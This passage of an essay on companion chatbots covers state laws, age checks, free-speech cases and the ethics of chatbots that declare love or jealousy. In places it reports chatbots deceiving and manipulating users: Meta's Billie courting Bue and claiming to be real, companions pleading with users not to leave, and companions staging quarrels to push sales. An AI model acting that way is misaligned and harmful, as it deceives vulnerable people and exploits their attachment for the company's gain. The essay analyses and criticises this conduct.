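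A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss the many people who find a partner in a general assistant. A company could also avoid such a law by changing its advertising.

California and Washington take a middle approach, defining companion chatbots by what they can do. Their definitions cover chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. A general assistant with stored memory may well qualify, but a shopping assistant that forgets each customer probably doesn't.

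New York's difficulty comes from combining a broad definition of the chatbots covered with a broad list of forbidden replies. Legislators could reasonably forbid every chatbot, even a shopping assistant, to beg a child not to leave, because no useful product needs to do that. Forbidding every chatbot to tell a child which of two essay drafts is better would be much more burdensome. Legislators who want to cover general assistants can limit the burden by keeping the list short.

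### Age checks on adults

A law that treats adults and children differently requires companies to tell them apart. The Business Council argued that New York's bill would put adults behind "an age verification wall" and make companies collect sensitive data about everyone. It also argued that the bill contradicts itself by defining a covered minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18 while still requiring age checks for everyone.

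Under the signed law, a company must check a user's age before it offers any of the twelve features. If a teenager gets past a proper check, the company isn't liable unless it actually knows that the user is a minor. Requiring the check prevents a company from avoiding the law by never asking users their age. That loophole is a real weakness of Washington's approach.

The law also requires companies to offer more than one way to check a user's age, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. A user's own word counts only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies can use the information they collect only for the check and must delete it immediately afterward. These protections are sensible, though an adult has no easy way to confirm that a company has deleted a face scan.

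California leaves less of the age checking to the chatbot company. A separate state law requires operating systems and app stores to supply a user's age bracket when they download and open an app, and SB 1119 requires companies to rely on that information first. An adult can then use several companions without sending each one a document to prove their age. The method depends on the device having the correct age, so a child with a parent's old phone could pass as an adult.

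The burden of an age check also depends on which features require it. Asking adults to prove their age before they begin a romance with a chatbot is a modest demand, comparable to checks for other adult services. But if New York's law covers ChatGPT, adults will have to prove their age before it can give an opinion or recall something personal from last week. Many people who don't want a companion chatbot would find that excessive.

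In CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), industry groups in California objected that some duties in a draft applied to "users" and not only to children. The signed law mostly refers to child users, but adults still come under the children's rules if a company chooses not to determine ages.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to regulate speech, especially based on its content. A ban on chatbots saying "I love you" regulates content, so a company challenging a companion chatbot law would probably begin with a First Amendment argument.

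The best-known ruling on the question came in the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the company hadn't explained why words generated by a language model should count as speech. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She let claims about the app's design proceed as product liability claims.

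That ruling gives legislators less support than some news reports suggested. Conway was ruling on an early motion in a trial court, and she didn't decide that chatbot output is never speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it because the parties settled.

If courts treat the replies as speech, protecting children won't automatically justify a ban. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, but that case concerned sexual material that states can lawfully keep from minors. None of the six sample replies is sexual, so *Brown* would hurt a state's defense of a rule against "I love you" more than *Paxton* would help it.

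States can reasonably answer *Brown* by arguing that a video game shows its player a story, while a companion speaks to a particular child about that child's own life, often for a company that earns more if the child stays. Governments regulate misleading and manipulative sales practices even when they consist only of words. On this view, reply F is more like a salesman refusing to let a customer leave than a scene in a novel.

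The argument works better for some rules than for others. A false claim to be human is a deception about the product, which governments have wide power to prohibit. A ban on simulating distress when a child tries to leave is narrow, and the tactic has an obvious commercial use. A general ban on romantic replies is harder to defend because it would also cover some harmless fiction, though a state could exempt stories in which the chatbot isn't courting the user. The ban on personal opinions looks hardest to defend, because it has little to do with companionship and stops a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two poems is better.

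Two days after Hochul signed New York's law, Bot Mutiny found no court decision on it. The law has a severability clause, which would keep the rest in force if a court struck down one part, so a successful challenge to the rule on opinions could leave the rules on relationships and claimed emotions in place.

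## Should adults be able to choose a companion that says it loves them?

Adults have a good claim to a companion that says "I love you" if they have asked for one. The main objections are much stronger against a chatbot that courts someone who never asked, or that presses a user to stay. Several middle positions take account of both points, but none settles every case alone.

### Does "I love you" deceive the user?

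The deception argument has three premises.

1. "I love you" tells the listener that the speaker has a certain feeling.
2. A chatbot has no such feeling, or nobody knows whether it has.
3. It is wrong to give people a false or unfounded belief that someone loves them.

It follows that a company does wrong when its chatbot declares love. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, is the best-known defender of this view, and wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, takes the softer view that pretended care is deceptive and therefore a problem unless it does enough good.

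The argument also assumes that users believe the declaration, and many don't. An adult who writes a prompt telling a chatbot to act as a devoted partner knows why it sounds devoted. Other users are harder to classify. One person quoted in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, wrote that their companion had to choose, in every interaction, between being Claude and being Aiden, their husband. This person knew which software they were using but still credited it with making a choice.

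The philosopher John Danaher disputes the second premise. In *Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020), he argues that nobody can look inside a human partner's mind either, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's love. If a machine's loving behaviour is rich and consistent enough, people should therefore treat the love as genuine. Danaher calls this view "ethical behaviourism". It is a claim about evidence and doesn't settle what love is.

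Kind, in *Love in the Time of AI*, rejects a similar argument by the writer David Levy because a good actor can behave lovingly without being in love, and so could a machine. Danaher could reply that watching actors for longer would expose them, since they stop behaving lovingly when the play ends. But even by Danaher's standard, the evidence that today's companions love anyone is poor. The model that declares love as Ani also plays a red panda, and it would treat the user as a stranger if someone deleted a few lines of its prompt.

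Danaher thinks it is worse for a machine to hide something it has than to display a feeling it may lack. One example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. A companion that promises to keep a secret while the company stores the conversation would do much the same.

Danaher recommends judging such cases by asking whose motives the machine's signals serve. He names the question after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him. A user who designs a devoted partner plays both Cyrano and Roxane, and is hardly a victim of what the partner says. With Ani, the company plays Cyrano, and it earns money if the user keeps chatting.

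The deception argument therefore works well against a companion that claims to be human or hides what the company wants, but it is much weaker against one that says it loves the user in a romance the user set up.

### Could a machine love someone back?

If a chatbot could love its user, its declaration of love might be true. Nyholm and Frank (2017), in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, conclude that mutual love between a person and a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve. They draw on three common ideas about love, which Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021) restate in *The Technological Future of Love*. The last column of the table applies those ideas to current companion chatbots.

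| Idea | What it requires | How current companions compare |
|---|---|---|
| A good match | The two suit each other | The user can edit the companion until it fits, and it would fit the next user as easily |
| Irreplaceability | Each values the other as a particular individual | The same model declares love to any number of people |
| Commitment | Each means to stay through bad times | The companion can't leave, and the company can withdraw it |

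A chatbot's promise to stay means little because it can't leave. A philosopher argues in Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is* that choosing someone means something because people don't have time to love everyone, whereas a companion that is always available gives up nothing to be there.

Kind adds that, on many accounts, love is something one feels, so a machine would have to be conscious to love anyone. Kind is more interested in whether a machine can be a suitable object of human love. Nobody takes a declared love of new shoes seriously, while it would be hard to object to loving a machine that was just like a person. In the more interesting cases between these extremes, Kind thinks pleasant conversation isn't enough, because a partner must also bring something to the relationship. A companion that rewrites its reply on request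 has the same defect as the robot copy of a dead man in an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, which switches to a different reaction whenever the man's partner dislikes the first.

In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue that a person cannot be a friend to an AI, because being a friend means caring about the friend's good for its own sake, and it makes no sense to care about an AI in that way. Some users try to, but on this view their care is misplaced. Defenders of friendship with machines reply that a one-sided relationship can still involve real affection and may be a new kind of friendship.

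The critics are probably right that relationships with current companions lack something valuable, but that doesn't show adults shouldn't have them. People are free to devote themselves to a football club or the memory of a dead husband, and neither loves them back. The lack of mutual love is a better reason to restrict what a company claims about its companion than to forbid the romance.

### Does the company exploit loneliness?

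*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that AI companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

1. Many people turn to companions because they are lonely.
2. The company earns more when those people become attached.
3. Declarations of love attach them without ending the loneliness.
4. It is wrong to profit from a need while keeping it alive.

The word "cruel" refers to the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", in which attachment to a hoped-for good gets in the way of living well. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, due to appear in 2027, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys propose the term "intimacy capitalism" for the ways companies shape people's intimate relationships and make money from them.

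Earlier research that Chen and Hiniker cite supports the first premise. But therapists and dating services also earn money from lonely people, and few would call that exploitation in itself. The charge of exploitation depends on the third premise, and the trials support only half of it. Companions don't seem to cure loneliness, but there is little sign that they prolong it.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* points out that paying for deception is a familiar part of the sex industry. A client there knows that the affection is part of a purchase and roughly when the purchase ends. A companion that starts a quarrel as the free messages run out may be unfair because it disguises a sales pitch as part of the relationship. Exploitation is a good objection to that practice, but it is hard to apply to an app that charges a flat fee, says "I love you" and doesn't pressure the user to keep chatting.

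### Does consent weaken as dependence grows?

A user's choice to have a romance with a chatbot may not be enough to make it appropriate, though it seems to answer most objections. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) explains why. It asks what a relationship with an AI assistant needs at a minimum to be appropriate, and takes three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics. The person must be capable of deciding, free from other people's control and informed about the relevant facts. The same conditions can be applied to a user who chooses a romance.

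1. Consent justifies a relationship only while those conditions hold.
2. A person who finds it extremely hard to leave can't decide freely whether to stay.
3. Romantic replies can bring a user to that point.

So what a user agreed to on the first evening can't justify everything the chatbot writes a year later.

Human love also makes leaving hard, but people don't conclude from this that a long marriage is invalid. Manzini and colleagues accept that people depend on each other, often unequally, but they think the inequality is greater with a machine. A person who manipulates a partner risks the partner's anger and loss of trust, while a chatbot has no feelings for the user to hurt. They are right about that, but users can also edit the chatbot's character, erase its memory of a quarrel or delete it, which no one can do to a spouse.

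Manzini and colleagues doubt that accepting the terms at sign-up covers everything that follows, because users can't foresee how the relationship will develop. This supports asking users for their consent again more than it supports a ban. A company could also ask new users how the companion should respond if they later want to spend less time with it. If a user chose "say goodnight and don't argue", the companion would still do so ten months later. The user could change the setting only outside a conversation, so that the companion's replies couldn't persuade them to change it during a quarrel.

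Manzini and colleagues also recommend that developers not deliberately create dependence, for example through content that makes users believe the AI missed them. This would count against sample reply B, "I missed you while you were away", which most proposals for limits don't restrict. The recommendation makes sense for a general assistant. But an adult who requests a romance is asking, in part, to be missed, and treating that as manipulation seems too strict unless it comes with pressure to return.

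### Do jealous characters teach people to expect jealousy?

People learn how partners behave partly from the partners they have had. If a chatbot presents jealousy as proof of love every night, the user may start to accept jealousy from other people or show it themselves. By this argument, companies shouldn't offer jealous companions even to adults who like them.

Philosophers who argue that companions shape what people expect from a partner have mostly written about undemanding companions rather than jealous ones. Manzini and colleagues worry about "frictionless" relationships, and quote a Replika user who preferred the chatbot because "People come with baggage, attitude, ego." Someone used to a partner without any of these may grow impatient with people who have them. Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that a chatbot had changed what they wanted from a human partner. If companions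 can do that, they can plausibly teach users that jealousy is normal, but a few interviews can't show how often this happens.

Defenders of jealous characters can point to novels. Many readers enjoy Heathcliff, the vengeful lover in *Wuthering Heights*, but choose gentle partners themselves. The comparison is limited because Heathcliff's jealousy is never about the reader. Still, it makes it hard to justify keeping jealous characters away from adults because of what adults might learn from them.

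A company can remove jealousy from a companion and still let it disagree with the user. The companion can dislike the user's favourite film, or say that a plan is bad, without treating the user's friends as rivals.

### Is it just fiction?

The best argument against limits is that adults may enjoy stories about things they would hate in real life. If a romance with a chatbot is a story in which the user plays a part, adults who understand this may enjoy the chatbot's expressions of love and jealousy.

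Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, defend the second step using the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, which Mallory had already applied to chatbots in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. When children play doctors, a cup can serve as a "prop" stethoscope, and within the game it is true that the doctor has a stethoscope. A novel is a more elaborate prop, and a chatbot's replies are props that respond to the player. This explains how people can be moved without being deluded, just as someone watching a horror film about snakes feels afraid without believing there are snakes in the room. On this account, a chatbot's "I love you" has a meaning inside the game even if it has none outside it, so it is no more a lie than the same words from an actor playing Romeo.

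Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who customised ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. She specified that Leo should be "dominant, possessive, and protective yet sweet and naughty". The chatbot then made its own additions to the story. For example, it built on a fantasy she had described by giving Leo two other lovers. She said she didn't believe Leo was real, but that his effects on her life were real.

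Voinea and colleagues argue that even if a companion chatbot is fiction, its company is morally responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. They call chatbots "leaky" fiction because the design weakens the barrier between the story and the rest of life. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an end and is hard to read during dinner with friends, a companion is always available, remembers the user's past, and writes in a window that looks like the one where real friends write. The company can also monitor conversations and change the chatbot after release, which a novelist can't do with a printed book. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) also concludes that treating chatbots as fiction doesn't resolve the ethical concerns.

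Fiction's effects on real life matter most when a character makes demands. An audience doesn't have to respond when Othello accuses Desdemona, but a user whose companion objects to the dress they're about to wear to a real party has to decide whether to go. The argument that a companion's jealousy is only fiction is much weaker when the character uses the story to control the user's evening than when the jealousy stays inside the story.

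### Comfort, privacy and shame

Some adults say a companion gives them comfort they can't get anywhere else. Taking it away would hurt them, and there should be a strong reason for doing that to people who have done nothing wrong. In the community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI*, 23% of discussions were about healing and personal change. People who weren't helped by a companion have less reason to join such a community, so the figure can't show how many users benefit.

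Sympathy without romance might comfort some of these people just as well, but someone who wants a partner may find it a poor substitute, and it would be presumptuous to tell them otherwise. Comfort is therefore a reason to let adults have affectionate replies. It is little reason to allow replies that plead or threaten, which hardly anyone describes as comforting.

A third argument against limits is that competent adults should run their own private lives unless they harm others. A romance with a chatbot mainly affects the person having it, so neither companies nor governments should forbid it for that person's own good. Teo and colleagues provide some support, arguing that people exercise their autonomy when they seek connection and develop their identity through a companion. They also doubt that designers could remove a companion's human-like qualities, because people imagine them anyway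 and a companion needs some of them to be a companion.

In *AI, intimacy, and the end of love*, Gertz replies that calling AI romance a personal choice hides the harm to others from mass data collection, the unseen work of content moderators, and data centres' use of water and energy. These harms are real, but they also arise when someone asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, so they can't justify a special rule about love. Manzini and colleagues give a better example of harm to others, a user who neglects dependent relatives.

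Restrictions may also stigmatise users by implying that their relationships are shameful or a kind of illness. Some users already feel ashamed. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, quotes the question "Is it wrong or bad to fall in love with an AI?" Other people wondered whether they were being unfaithful to a human partner or abusing the chatbot, and a small number of posts condemned other users' sexual or violent role play. The study does not show that limits on chatbots cause this shame.

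Privacy is a strong argument against banning romance with companion chatbots, but a weak one against many smaller limits, which restrict the company without overriding the user's choice. For example, if a chatbot is barred from starting a romance unprompted, an adult who wants one can still ask for it. But barring a chatbot from acting jealous when an adult has asked it to does override their choice, and no one has yet produced enough evidence of harm to justify that.

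### Will people move to less careful products?

If careful companies impose limits, attached users may leave for careless ones and end up worse off. Some people moved their companions to another company's model when ChatGPT became stricter, so the concern is realistic. Whether it is reason enough to reject a limit depends on how many users leave and how much worse the alternative is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a product does 10 units of harm to each user, a limit would reduce this to 4, and a careless competitor does 20. If a share *s* of users switch to the competitor because of the limit, average harm is 4 × (1 − *s*) + 20 × *s*, which is below 10 when *s* is less than 0.375. So the limit reduces average harm if fewer than three in eight users switch. If the limit reduced harm to each remaining user only to 9, average harm would rise once more than one in eleven switched.

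Nobody has measured how many users leave when romantic companions are limited, or how much harm the limits prevent. Even so, a company should probably avoid limits that drive many people away while preventing little harm. A ban on all romance would probably lose far more users than a ban on pleading, since few people choose a companion because it pleads. A law covering every provider would leave users fewer alternatives, although determined users could still run a downloadable model on their own computers.

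### Why a default needs more justification than an option

Most arguments against limits assume that the user chose the romance, so they don't justify a company making romance the default, the setting users get if they do nothing. The case for treating defaults more strictly has three steps.

1. An adult's choice can justify exposing them to a risk that would otherwise need another justification.
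2. People who merely receive a default have often made no such choice.
3. So a company needs a further reason for a romantic default that it doesn't need for a romantic option.

The second step is well supported. Many more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically, even when they can opt out. Manzini and colleagues note that people using digital services often accept whatever default is easiest. A user who never switches off a flirtatious manner may like it, or may not know it can be switched off. Defaults can also create the preference they appear to satisfy, because someone who has grown attached to an affectionate chatbot over several months may no longer want to turn the affection off.

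One reply is that every chatbot needs some default manner, and a reserved one is also the company's choice for the user. With a reserved default, shy people and those ashamed of wanting an AI partner may never ask for one. Someone who installs an app advertised as an AI girlfriend has already asked, and would find it absurd to have to ask again.

This reply is correct as far as it goes, so the question becomes which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the share of users who want romance, *A* the cost of having to ask for it, and *U* the cost of an unwanted advance. A romantic default does less harm only if

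*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

About 2.4% of American adults online had recently used AI for romantic chat. If the same share of a general assistant's users wanted romance, having to ask for it would need to be about 41 times as bad as an unwanted advance for a romantic default to make sense. In an app sold as a girlfriend, where perhaps 90% of users want romance, asking would need to be only one-ninth as bad. The same comparison shows why "companion" is an awkward label. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic companion, so a romantic default would be better there only if asking, which means choosing from a menu, were worse than an unwanted advance.

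The formula uses averages, which hide the worst cases. A user who misses out on a romance can ask for one the next week, but Bue died after Meta's chatbot Billie made advances to him, and his family can't undo that. This is another reason to make a general assistant, or a chatbot presented as a sister, wait until the user asks for romance.

### Four middle positions and three cases

There are at least four positions between a ban on romance and no limits at all. The table applies each to Billie's courtship of Bue, an adult who designs a devoted partner, and an adult who asks for a jealous husband in a story.

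| Position | Billie and Bue | A devoted partner | A jealous husband in a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance only when the user asks | Stops the courtship, if "asks" means a clear request | Allowed | Allowed |
| Romance allowed, possessive replies barred | Allows almost all of it | Allowed, without jealousy | Barred, unless the rule exempts stories |
| Possessive replies only in fiction the user starts and can stop | Allows almost all of it | Allowed, with jealousy only inside a scene | Allowed |
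| Truthful answers to sincere questions | Stops the claim to be real, but allows the flirting | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the first position would have prevented the courtship itself, and a loose version of it would have failed because a model could take Bue's friendly messages as an invitation. So the user has to make the request explicitly, through a setting or in a plain sentence. The chatbot also can't raise the subject, because asking "did you mean something more?" is itself an advance.

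Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed a similar principle for friendship, writing that ChatGPT should act like a friend if the user wants it to, according to Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025). Applying this to romance would disadvantage people whose relationships developed unplanned, as most of those on one Reddit forum did. A strict rule would have limited their chatbots to friendship until they asked for romance. Most of them could presumably have asked, and a user who enjoys a slow courtship could request one that starts between strangers.

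The second position fits a long-term companion best. The devoted partner can still say "I love you" and "I missed you", and loses only the replies that set it against the user's friends or make it hard for the user to leave. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, and a classifier will sometimes confuse "You're the only one for me", which expresses devotion, with "nobody else understands you", which belittles everyone the user knows. The position is also paternalistic towards someone like Ayrin, who knowingly asked for a possessive boyfriend.

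Allowing possessiveness as fiction deals better with her case, but each of its conditions takes some work to meet. First, the user must have started this particular fiction. Opening a chat isn't enough if the user doesn't know that the character is possessive, as happened with one of Chen and Hiniker's participants, so such characters need at least a label. Second, the user must be able to stop. Asking the character to stop isn't reliable, because the model may treat the request as part of the drama. A button that ends the scene and removes it from the text the model reads would be much safer.

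Even then, the jealousy should concern events in the story. Leo could resent a rival whom Ayrin had invented, but shouldn't send her a jealous notification while she is out with a real friend. Some users would be disappointed, because jealousy about their real lives is what excites them. But that kind of jealousy also gives the character power over their lives, and the argument that it's only fiction doesn't cover it.

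Truthful answers are the easiest of the four to defend, because a user who wants to keep up the fiction needn't ask. The difficulty is telling when the question is sincere. A detective in a mystery may swear to another character that he is flesh and blood, and the user may ask "are you real?" as part of a scene. Bue, by contrast, wanted an address, which he didn't need for any story. When the signs are unclear, the chatbot should tell the truth, because spoiling a scene does less harm than sending someone to a train station to meet a person who doesn't exist.

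The truthful answer is harder to determine when a user sincerely asks, "Do you love me?" "Yes" claims more than anyone knows. A flat "no" is closer to the evidence, but Danaher's theory would not support it in every case, and it may be needlessly cruel. A companion could answer that it is an AI, that its affection belongs to a character someone wrote, and that there is no good reason to think it feels love as a person does. If the user then asks who wrote the character, or whether the company gains when they stay, the companion should answer that too.
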